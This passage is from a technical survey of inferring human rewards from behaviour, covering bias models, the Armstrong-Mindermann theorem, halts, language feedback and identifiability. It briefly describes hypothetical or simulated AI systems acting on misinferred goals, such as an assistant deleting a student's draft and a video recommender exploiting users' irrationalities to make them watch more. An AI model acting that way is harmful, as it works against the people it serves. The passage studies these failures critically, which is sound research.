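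Modelling this bias can reverse the inferred preference. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids a doughnut shop. A model without the bias infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their model, which includes the bias, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour could be a way to avoid temptation.

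Of 50 people who judged the same three trips, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points. In another test, 120 people rated explanations for a single trip, knowing that the person had favoured the café before. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation when the person stopped for a doughnut, and avoiding temptation when the person took the detour. Both tests compare the model with people's guesses about a fictional diner, so they can show whether the model agrees with human judges but not whether either is right.

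The model also defines the preferred option as the one with the higher total reward before discounting. In the example above, that is the café, with a total of 10 against 3 for the doughnut. Someone else could argue that the choice at the shop's door shows what the person really wants. The three lunches don't show which definition is right, so the model's definition is an assumption that Evans and colleagues made when they wrote it.

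This approach also needs the right list of biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work. But an observer that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

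### Trading reliability against the size of the reward

Inferring the biases from behaviour along with the reward can fail even when the only unknown about the person's planning is β, as the rug example shows. As in the desk-and-window example, we can infer only the product of β and the difference in returns from the person's choices. Here that product is β(2w − 2), and the table shows three combinations of β and w for which it equals 2. A negative β describes a person who tends to choose the worse option. The last column gives the predictions for another room, where the long route takes 8 steps and everything else is the same.

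| Rug penalty and reliability | Probability of the long route | Better route for the robot | Probability of the long route in the other room |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, β = 1 | 0.88 | Long | 0.50 |
| w = 3, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | Long | 0.73 |
| w = 0, β = −1 | 0.88 | Short | 0.98 |

No number of trips across the first room can distinguish the three. If the robot settles on w = 0 but the true value is w = 2, it will take the short route and lose 2 on every trip.

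Observing trips across the other room would distinguish them, but only if the person is equally reliable in both rooms. Extra environments help when the observer knows how people turn rewards into actions. For example, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can recover a reward, up to a constant, from two optimal agents that share it but face different dynamics or discount rates.

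Even with a constant β, one ambiguity remains in every possible room. Reversing every reward makes the goal worth −10, each step worth 1 and each rug step worth another 2. If β also changes from 1 to −1, the two minus signs cancel in the exponent, so the predictions in every room are identical to those for w = 2 and β = 1. A robot that adopted the reversed reward would stay away from the goal and walk up and down on the rug.

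### Planners and rewards

Paul Christiano, who later led the work on comparing video clips, posed the general problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and asked whether the observer could find even a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considered it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a robot imitate them. To do better than the person, the robot needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't provide one. Christiano thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

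Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this worry as a theorem. They define a *planner* as a map from reward functions to policies. The planner determines what a person does given what they want, so it contains all of their rationality, biases and limitations. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π in every state, so further observation adds nothing.

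Any reward function then fits any policy π, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. The table describes three planner and reward pairs that are especially easy to construct, for a person who always walks around the rug.

| Planner | Reward function | Implied description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and walks around the rug anyway |
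| Rational: chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Anti-rational: chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Dislikes everything they do and does it anyway |

These *degenerate* pairs predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but their rewards are terrible goals for a robot. Under the zero reward, every action is equally good. The reward in the second row makes the robot copy the person, mistakes included, and the reward in the third row makes it do anything except what the person does.

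The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy a robot follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Since every reward function fits the observed behaviour, the robot cannot use that behaviour to rule this one out.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs

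Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into the person's policy, so the policy needs at most a slightly longer program than the pair.
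2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, they amount to "ignore the reward and follow this policy".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, where c is a limit on the length of all these extra instructions.

A similar argument applies to the pair formed by reversing both the true planner and the true reward. Reversing them takes a short instruction, so the length of this pair differs from that of the true pair by at most c.

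The constant c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and all other pairs take many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which the instructions above are short, a requirement they consider reasonable. They do not calculate c for any language.

The proof also doesn't establish how long the true pair is, and small differences in length matter a great deal because each extra bit halves a candidate's probability under the usual simplicity prior. Suppose c is 50 and the degenerate pairs take 1,000,050 bits. The proof allows the true pair to take 1,000,000 bits, which would make it 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as probable as each degenerate pair under that prior. It also allows the true pair to take 1,000,100 bits, which would make each degenerate pair more probable than the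 true pair by the same factor.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity points to the wrong answer also depends on the true pair being considerably more complex than the behaviour itself. They present this as a conjecture and give several reasons for it. The true pair has to specify how far the person falls short of rationality in every situation, including how much an irrelevant number influences what they will pay for chocolate and why it influences them less when they buy wine. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is the same everywhere. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures and individuals, and people sometimes change their minds about whether a choice was rational. Nobody has found a simple procedure for making these judgements from behaviour.

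These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but the argument works only if the pair is more complex than the behaviour, which is complex too. If the brain does combine something like a reward with something like a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both, and the information about biases would then add almost no complexity. In physics, one could similarly put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists choose between theories. So the conjecture may be true, but the case for it is much weaker than the proof about the degenerate pairs.

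The pair with both the planner and the reward reversed is harder to rule out. A program that searches for the worst option is about as long as one that searches for the best, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the true pair, whether or not the conjecture holds. Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because that planner only has to carry out the observed behaviour.

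### Assumptions that do not come from behaviour

People do infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and that this is bad, or that moral values take priority over matters of taste. Such assumptions exclude many degenerate pairs, but Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, partly because people aren't aware of all the assumptions they make.

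Another possible source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can win only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing as if he had it. Alice may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may love Bob, want him to win, and be relying on his confident manner. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

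### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how much an observer could learn about the way a person plans with a few added assumptions. They assumed that the person plans the same way in similar environments. Because this does not rule out a person who has the opposite reward and plans to minimise it, they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

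In both methods, a neural network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network imitates the person's planning, the program holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's policy matches the person's. The method with known rewards trains the network on 7,000 policies and their rewards, then infers the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The method that assumes near-optimal behaviour first trains the network on simulated optimal agents. It then infers provisional rewards from 8,000 policies and adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit those policies better.

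The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. They included an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a planner that looked only a few steps ahead, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would work, and one that underestimated it. Each came with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The table shows how much reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

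| Method | All twelve | Optimal, no noise | Optimal, with noise | Naive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Network, starts near optimal and adapts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Network, adapts without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
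| Exact planner in place of the network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. But the network plans only approximately, and the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1 per cent with an exact planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner scored over 96 per cent even for four of the five biased ones. But the exact planner failed badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, so it did worse than both learning methods over all twelve.

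The fifth row is the clearest experimental illustration of the theorem. As Christiano's argument would suggest, the version without a near-optimal start predicted actions better than the version with one, even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and used each method to predict the optimal demonstrator's next actions, it was right 72.4 per cent of the time, against 63.6 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start.

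The tests involved no people, and the measure was forgiving, since a robot could score close to the maximum by finding the best square and staying there. Each added assumption is also harder to satisfy outside the simulation. The known rewards have to come from a source other than behaviour. Researchers could, for instance, pay people to play a game with fixed prizes, but people may have different biases at home. The assumption that people act near-optimally is least plausible for people like the smoker, whose behaviour departs furthest from what they want.

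Gorman and Armstrong also raise a safety objection to learning the biases first. They simulated a program that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and is designed to get the user to watch to the end. Some features of a video match the user's preferences, while others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit the user's irrationality. A program given full information about both the preferences and the irrationalities got users to finish 77 per cent of its videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video the user would prefer got them to finish only 46 per cent, but left them better off. Among programs that were given one kind of information and had to learn the other, those given the preferences did less harm than those given the irrationalities. The simulation gives users no benefit from the exploitative features, so some of this harm follows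 from its design. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about training an accurate model of human biases before knowing what people want.

### Later answers

Later work has mostly tried to find assumptions that are weaker or easier to defend, but adding assumptions doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) gave the observer explicit models of values and norms and searched all the possibilities in a simple setting, but ambiguity remained. Asking counterfactual questions reduced the ambiguity without requiring too many interactions with people.

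A bias can help an observer infer rewards if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would move away from a hole whichever of two rewards was larger, so their behaviour gives no information about the rewards. An optimistic person would take the risk and head for the larger reward, but this helps only an observer who already knows that the person is an optimist.

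*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an observer can infer some of a person's values from their other values. If Miriam gets a flu shot, she probably values being vaccinated, and therefore probably also values not having the flu. This could greatly reduce the amount of behaviour an observer needs to see. But the inference assumes that Miriam is rational about means and ends, which is the assumption in question. It also doesn't rule out the opposite values. A person who wants the flu has reason to dislike vaccination, so the reversed values are just as consistent with each other, and an anti-rational planner would still have that person get the shot.

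Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, relax the assumption that the person is already close to optimal and study inference from someone who is still learning. They assume either that the person's policy converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy or that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning roughly that their average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. These assumptions are more realistic for a newcomer to a city or a game, who makes many mistakes at first, but they would not cover the smoker, who may make the same mistake for decades.

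## One formula for every type of evidence, 2020

By 2020, researchers had a separate method for each type of evidence, and most of these methods used some version of the Boltzmann rule. Jeon and colleagues argued that a single formula could cover nearly all of them. They treat behaviour as a *reward-rational implicit choice*, meaning that the person picks an option from some set, often without listing the alternatives, and is more likely to pick better options. The formula makes researchers state what they are assuming about each type of behaviour, but it doesn't solve the problem of telling goals from irrationality, because it assumes in advance how people make mistakes.

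### Choice set and grounding

To use the formula, a researcher first has to specify the choice set. In a comparison, the set is explicit because the person sees both options, while in a demonstration it is implicit and contains every trajectory the person could have produced. Implicit sets are useful because people can search through far more options than anyone could show them, but an observer who cannot see the set may assume the wrong one.

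The researcher also has to specify a *grounding*, a map ψ from what the person did or said to the trajectories it stands for. A reward function gives a value to a trajectory but not to a sentence or the press of a switch. With a grounding, the Boltzmann rule becomes

P(c | R) = exp(β · G(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · G(ψ(c′)))

Here G(ψ(c)) is the return of the trajectory that option c stands for, or the average return if c stands for several.

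As β grows, the person becomes certain to pick the best option, and the evidence turns into a list of inequalities:

G(ψ(c)) ≥ G(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in the choice set

In the room with the rug, a person who takes the long route shows that 4 ≥ 6 − 2w, so w is at least 1. Inequalities are easier to compute with than probabilities, but they assume that the person never makes mistakes.

| Evidence type | Choice set | Grounding | Assumption about the person |
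|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each stands for itself | Can judge both |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | Each stands for itself | Could have produced any of them |
| Correction | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push | Has the whole bent path in mind |
| Improved trajectory | The robot's path and the improved one | Each stands for itself | Prefers the improved path, which need not be the best |
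| Halt | Halting and doing nothing | Staying put from now on, or the robot's planned path | Knows what the robot was about to do |
| Language | Every instruction in use for the task | All trajectories that fit the words, equally likely | Knows which trajectories fit which words |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour under that reward in the training environment | Can predict that behaviour |
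| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | The robot's trajectory for +1, the expected one for −1 | Expected a particular trajectory |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | All pasts that end in that state, equally likely | Chose among whole states |

Jeon and colleagues had to alter some of the original methods to fit them into this table. In the table, a −1 counts as a choice of the trajectory the person expected over the one the robot took, rather than as a negative reward to add up. This is in line with the dog-training study by MacGlashan and colleagues. If w = 2 and the person expected the long route but the robot took the short one, the returns are 4 and 2, so the person gives a −1 with probability 0.88 at β = 1. If the robot does exactly what the person expected, the returns are equal and the formula predicts a +1 only half the time, which seems low for a satisfied trainer.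 The observer also has to guess what the person expected.

The change in how the state of a room is treated as evidence is more technical but can matter more. Shah and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced the observed state. Jeon and colleagues average the returns of those pasts and put the average in the exponent, and they note that the two versions are not equivalent. Suppose an intact vase could result from an ordinary walk around it, with a return of 4, or from an absurd detour, with a return of −20. A broken vase has only one possible past, with a return of 2. At β = 1, adding up the probabilities gives the intact vase a probability of 0.88, because the detour adds almost nothing to the sum. Averaging gives the intact vase an average return of −8 and a probability of about 0.00005.

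### What a halt reveals

The off-switch game showed when a robot should let a person halt it, but Jeon and colleagues point out that earlier work had not explained how to infer a reward from a halt. In their version, a halted robot stays where it is for the rest of the task. Suppose a robot sets off across the room on the short route and the person switches it off after one step. The robot's return is −1, for the step it has taken, whereas it would have been 6 − 2w if the person had done nothing.

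| Candidate | Return after a halt | Return without a halt | Probability of a halt | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | −1 | 6 | 0.0009 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| w = 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

One halt thus raises the belief in w = 2 as much as watching the person take the long route twice. But a halt is very unlikely under either candidate. Even if w = 2, halting the robot is a mistake, because crossing the rug is better than never reaching the goal. A perfectly rational person would halt the robot only if −1 ≥ 6 − 2w, that is, if w ≥ 3.5. If the observer adds w = 5 as a third candidate, equally likely beforehand, the halt raises its probability to 0.95 and lowers the probability of w = 2 to 0.05.

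The options may be incomplete too. The person may intend to send the robot back and around the rug, which would return 2 in total. Then a halt has a probability of 0.50 if w = 2, so it is no longer surprising. Or the person may halt the robot for an unrelated reason, such as wanting quiet for a phone call. If that happens on just 1 per cent of trips, the belief in w = 2 rises only to 0.84. When the observed behaviour is this improbable under every candidate, the observer has more reason to doubt the model than to trust the figure of 0.98.

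Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model stops differently. In their *hazard model*, the chance of a stop grows as the robot's mistakes accumulate. Let Δ_t be the expected return that the robot gave up at step t by not taking the best action. If the person has not yet stopped the robot, the chance of a stop at step τ is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ_t)

where the sum runs over all steps up to τ. The number λ sets how unforgiving the person is, and ρ, which is at most 1, makes older mistakes count less. The probability that the person first stops the robot at step τ is h(τ) times the probability that they let all the earlier steps pass.

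In the room, if w = 2, the first step on the short route reduces the best total still available from 4 to 2. Suppose later steps don't reduce it further, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 1. The chance of a stop is then 18 per cent at each step and 55 per cent over the four steps, which is more believable for someone who dislikes what the robot is doing. A trip without a stop is also evidence, lowering the probability that w = 2 from 0.50 to 0.31. Under the 2020 formula, the same trip would lower it only to 0.49.

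The hazard model also has weaknesses. If w = 0, the short route is the best one, so the chance of a stop is zero, and a single stop for an unrelated reason, such as answering the phone, would permanently rule out w = 0. The model also fits preventive stops poorly. A robot heading for a vase has given up very little while it can still turn aside, so the predicted chance of a stop stays low until the step that breaks the vase. The 2020 formula handles this case better because it includes the robot's whole planned path. Baur and colleagues generated their stops from the hazard model, so their results do not show which model describes people better.

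### What people leave unsaid

Jeon and colleagues illustrate why the choice set matters for language with a robot that is told "Don't go into the water." The robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so.

Suppose the robot can stay dry by walking around the water or by standing still. The outcome the person wants is worth 4 and the other is worth 0. The person can say "Don't go into the water", which fits both outcomes, or "Stay where you are", which fits only standing still.

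| What the person wants | Average return, "Don't go into the water" | Return, "Stay where you are" | Probability of "Don't go into the water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks around | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Robot stands still | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |

The person's words have the same average return in both rows, but the robot can still infer that the person probably wants it to walk around, because the person could have said "Stay where you are" but didn't. If the starting odds are even, the probability is 0.88.

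Linguists call this kind of inference *pragmatic*. Jeon and colleagues describe their formula for language as equivalent to the *Rational Speech Acts* model from cognitive science, in which a listener asks why a speaker chose these words over others. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the model with an example in which Alice says that she ate some of the cookies. Her listener infers that she did not eat them all, because if she had, "all" would have been more precise.

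Sumers and colleagues also ask when a helpful speaker should give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, and when a description, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. Their speaker tries to maximise the listener's average reward over the next H choices:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the expected reward from the mushrooms in view, and U_future is the expected reward from a patch that neither person has seen. In simulations, instructions did better when H was small. As H grew, speakers who could use either instructions or descriptions came to use only descriptions, because an instruction to pick one mushroom is little help in a patch that doesn't contain it.

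A listener therefore has to consider how far ahead the speaker was thinking, or the horizon H. According to *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), if the listener knows H, the inference is equivalent to inverse reward design, with the utterance in place of the written reward. A listener who assumes the wrong H may choose worse mushrooms. A listener who infers H along with the reward draws more cautious conclusions and avoids this risk.

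Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, tested a similar idea on messages from real people. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could have called the same flight "the expensive flight", so the wording suggests that the airline matters more to them than the price. Their model of the speaker mixes two motives:

P(u | R) = α · P_action(u | R) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | R)

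The first term is the probability that someone who only wants the right flight booked now would send message u. The second is the probability that someone describing their preferences in general would send it. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5.

The researchers recruited pairs of online workers, who played 813 games and wrote 2,568 messages. One player saw randomly drawn preferences over eight flight features and described the best of three flights to the other, who tried to book it. They then gave the messages to several programs and measured how often the reward each program inferred ranked the best flight first in new sets of three.

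| Evidence the program used | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the message referred to | 52.8% |
| Only what the message revealed about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of three of the eight preferences | 60.2% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent. Using both kinds of evidence was significantly better than using either alone, but most of the improvement over the first row came from the wording. The reference to a particular flight became more useful over several rounds, because people kept mentioning the same few strong preferences while each new choice of flight revealed something about all eight features. Some messages remained ambiguous, since a person who likes "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may only be identifying a flight. A program that always chose correctly between the first two kinds of evidence would have reached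 62.9 per cent.

These figures come from the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players communicated best, so the figures may overstate what a program could learn from ordinary messages. The players were also expressing preferences that the researchers had assigned them.

People can also tell a robot in words how to change what it is doing. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches one trajectory and says something like "move farther from the stove". To interpret such sentences, the researchers trained neural networks on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. The networks represent trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding a sentence's numbers to a trajectory's represents an imaginary trajectory with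 the requested change.

The program then learns that the person prefers the changed trajectory both to the original and to the trajectories that other sentences would have produced. If the person mentions the stove, the robot's speed is probably less of a problem, since the person could have mentioned that instead. In simulations, learning from both kinds of comparison worked better than learning from either alone.

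Ten people also taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 responses in comparative language and 20 ordinary comparisons. Their average survey scores were 23.9 per cent higher for language, and they rated the resulting trajectories higher overall. Language responses also took 11.3 per cent less time, even though participants had to type them, because they watched only one trajectory at a time. However, eight participants found comparisons convenient, while only six found language convenient. All ten had already used the language system in an earlier study, which may have influenced their answers. Hirota and colleagues also point out that real remarks are often vaguer than the ones their system handles. For example, "Be careful around that stove" doesn't specify what the robot should change.

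### Halting when a correction was possible

If a person can either halt a robot or push it onto another path, their decision to halt is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a *meta-choice*. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal worth 10 and will cross three squares of wet paint. Pushing it would move it to a path with one painted square, and halting it would give a reward of 0. The penalty per painted square is either 5 or 12, with equal probability.

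| Penalty per square | Continue | Push | Halt | Probability of a halt if no push is possible | Probability of a halt if a push is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 12 | −26 | −2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

If the person can only halt the robot or do nothing, they will almost certainly halt it whichever penalty is right, so the halt doesn't help the observer decide between the penalties. If the person could also have pushed the robot, the halt raises the observer's belief in the higher penalty from 0.50 to 0.99, because with a penalty of 5 they would have pushed it.

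Jeon and colleagues model this in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, with probabilities that depend on the expected return from each type, then picks an option of that type. Each stage has its own rationality parameter, so a person can be good at choosing between a push and a halt but clumsy at pushing. In the table, both parameters are 1.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people in a grid world with lava, where the person could stop the robot or correct its path. Robots that took the meta-choice into account inferred more from the same feedback and performed better in new environments. The advantage grew with β₀, the rationality parameter for the choice of feedback type, and vanished at β₀ = 0, where the person picks a type at random. A robot that assumed such a person was choosing carefully formed very inaccurate beliefs and performed much worse. When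 people chose with moderate reliability, the robot's exact estimate of β₀ mattered little. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should ignore the meta-choice if the person seems bad at choosing between types.

They also mention that pressing a button takes less effort than pushing a heavy arm, so a person might halt the robot even when a push would have led to a better result. An observer who ignores this would overestimate the penalty for paint. The formula could account for the effort each type of feedback takes, but someone would have to measure it. Meta-choice also applies only to deliberate communication, so it doesn't cover people who left a vase intact on the floor before the robot arrived, because they weren't choosing that over pushing the robot.

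### Which type to ask for

A robot that can learn from several types of evidence can also choose which one to request. Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the type with the highest expected *information gain*, the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward. In the room, with even odds on w = 0 and w = 2 and β = 1, asking the person to compare the two routes gains 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. Walking along the short route and waiting for a halt gains only 0.02 bits because, although a halt would be very informative, the person would hardly ever halt the robot.

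Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight simulated grid worlds, using four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the colours of the squares, and the robot could make ten requests. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little about the reward. They soon added little new information, and comparisons became more useful for fine-tuning the estimate. A robot that could request both types learned faster than one that used only comparisons, and it ended with a better estimate than one that used only demonstrations.

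This pattern makes sense because a demonstration compares one trajectory with all the others at once but only shows which is best. A comparison can involve two trajectories that are both far from the best, so it can distinguish between reward functions that no demonstration in the same environment could tell apart.

The experiment probably made demonstrations look better than they would in practice, because the simulated people never made mistakes. The selection rule also compared the average result of a demonstration with the worst result of a comparison, which favours demonstrations. It ignored the person's time, although the researchers note that this is easy to include. Hirota and colleagues also tried making the most informative requests, by choosing which trajectory to show next. Ten people gave this method slightly higher survey scores than random requests, but the improvement in the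 robot's trajectories was not statistically significant.

Jeon and colleagues also suggest using their formula for new types of feedback. For instance, a person could mark the best ten-step stretch of a long trajectory. The choice set would contain all the ten-step stretches in that trajectory, and each would stand for itself. The researchers expect this approach to work for many types of feedback, but not all.

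## How much unlimited evidence can reveal, 2021 to 2026

Even a robot that chooses its questions well gets only a limited number of answers. From 2021, several researchers studied what each type of evidence would reveal if it were unlimited. They assumed that the model of human behaviour was exactly right, including the value of β. Any ambiguity about the reward function that remains under these assumptions is called partial identifiability.

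### What noisy demonstrations determine

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out how much unlimited noisy demonstrations can reveal about a reward. They assumed that the person demonstrating expects to act with some randomness at later steps too, like the workers and firms in the economists' models. As Kang explains, two rewards on states and actions predict the same behaviour from such a person exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. The economists Magnac and Thesmar had proved the corresponding result for their models in 2002. Also in 2021, Kim, Garg and colleagues studied the problem for particular classes of task in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

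A short formula describes all the rewards that fit. With β = 1, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability, known to the observer, that the person takes action a in state s, and E averages over the possible next states s′. For any choice of numbers v(s), one for each state, the formula gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Under that reward, v(s) is the value the person would place on being in state s.

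In the earlier example of potential shaping, a person at A could go to the goal directly or through B. With γ = 0.9, the person went through B with probability 0.88, and the log probabilities are −0.13 for going through B and −2.13 for going directly. If the observer picks v(A) = 8.13 and v(B) = 10, the formula gives the original rewards of −1 for the move from A to B, 10 for the move from B to the goal and 6 for the direct move. If the observer picks v(A) = 4.13 and v(B) = 0, it gives the shaped rewards of 4, 0 and 2 for the same moves.

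In a room with 100 squares and five actions, an observer has 500 rewards to infer, one for each action in each square. The probabilities of the five actions in a square must sum to 1, so the behaviour provides only 400 independent numbers. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each square, however long the observer watches.

### A second discount rate or a second environment

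Under Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's conditions, nearly all of this freedom disappears if the observer also watches someone with the same reward but a different discount rate or environment. The table shows the example with a second person who discounts at 0.5.

| Rewards (A to B, B to goal, A to goal) | Probability of going through B, γ = 0.9 | Probability of going through B, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 10, 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
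| 4, 0, 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The impatient person usually goes direct under the original rewards, because the large prize at the end is worth much less to them. With the shaped rewards, the benefit of going through B comes immediately, so impatience makes no difference.

The observer can also calculate the prize. Let the three rewards be x, y and z. The patient person's choices show that x + 0.9y − z = 2, and the impatient person's show that x + 0.5y − z = −2. Subtracting gives 0.4y = 4, so y, the reward for the last move, is 10. It follows that x is 7 less than z, but the observer can't determine either value, because every trip from A includes exactly one of the two moves that earn x and z.

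People's discount rates are not known, but an experimenter can imitate a change in them. If a game has a 44 per cent chance of ending after each step, and the player can gain or lose nothing once it ends, a player with a discount rate of 0.9 should behave as if the rate were 0.5.

A second environment works in a similar way. In the room with 100 squares, the observer has 100 unknown values. A second room with the same squares and actions, but where the actions have different effects, adds 100 more. The formula has to give the same 500 rewards in both rooms, which makes 500 equations for 200 unknowns. These equations usually determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. But a second room where every action has the same effect as in the first would add no information.

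Economists more often settle the matter by assumption. Kang describes the *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward the researcher claims to know already. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, replacing the engine was the anchor, and the model specified its cost in advance. Suppose the person in the example can also give up at A or at B, and that giving up is worth 0. The observer can then work out the reward for the last move from the odds of finishing against giving up at B, and the other two rewards from the odds at A. With β = 1, however, the person gives up at A on only about 3 trips in 10,000 and at B on about 1 in 22,000, so the observer would need a great deal of data.

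Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true of behaviour in the original environment, but a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions elsewhere. If the true reward for giving up halfway is −5, an observer who sets it to 0 will infer rewards of −5.5, 15 and 6. These fit the patient person's behaviour perfectly, but they predict that about 2 per cent of the impatient person's completed trips go through B, when the true figure is 12 per cent.

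### Rewards that a data source cannot separate

Skalse and colleagues extended this analysis to other types of evidence. Each source divides the possible rewards into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), where f(R) is the unlimited data that the source would produce under the reward R. The data can identify the right group but not the right reward within it.

The intended use of the reward is another function, g, which might compute the best policy for a particular room. In these symbols, the ambiguity is harmless if

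f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all pairs of rewards. The same test ranks data sources. If f₁(R₁) = f₁(R₂) always implies f₂(R₁) = f₂(R₂), then the first source is at least as informative as the second.

For each source, the table lists the changes to a reward R that an observer cannot detect within one known environment. Where β appears in the human model, the observer knows its value. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, and a whole trajectory runs from a starting state to the end.

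| Evidence | Changes that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, and any change that keeps the average E[R(s, a, s′)] for each state and action |
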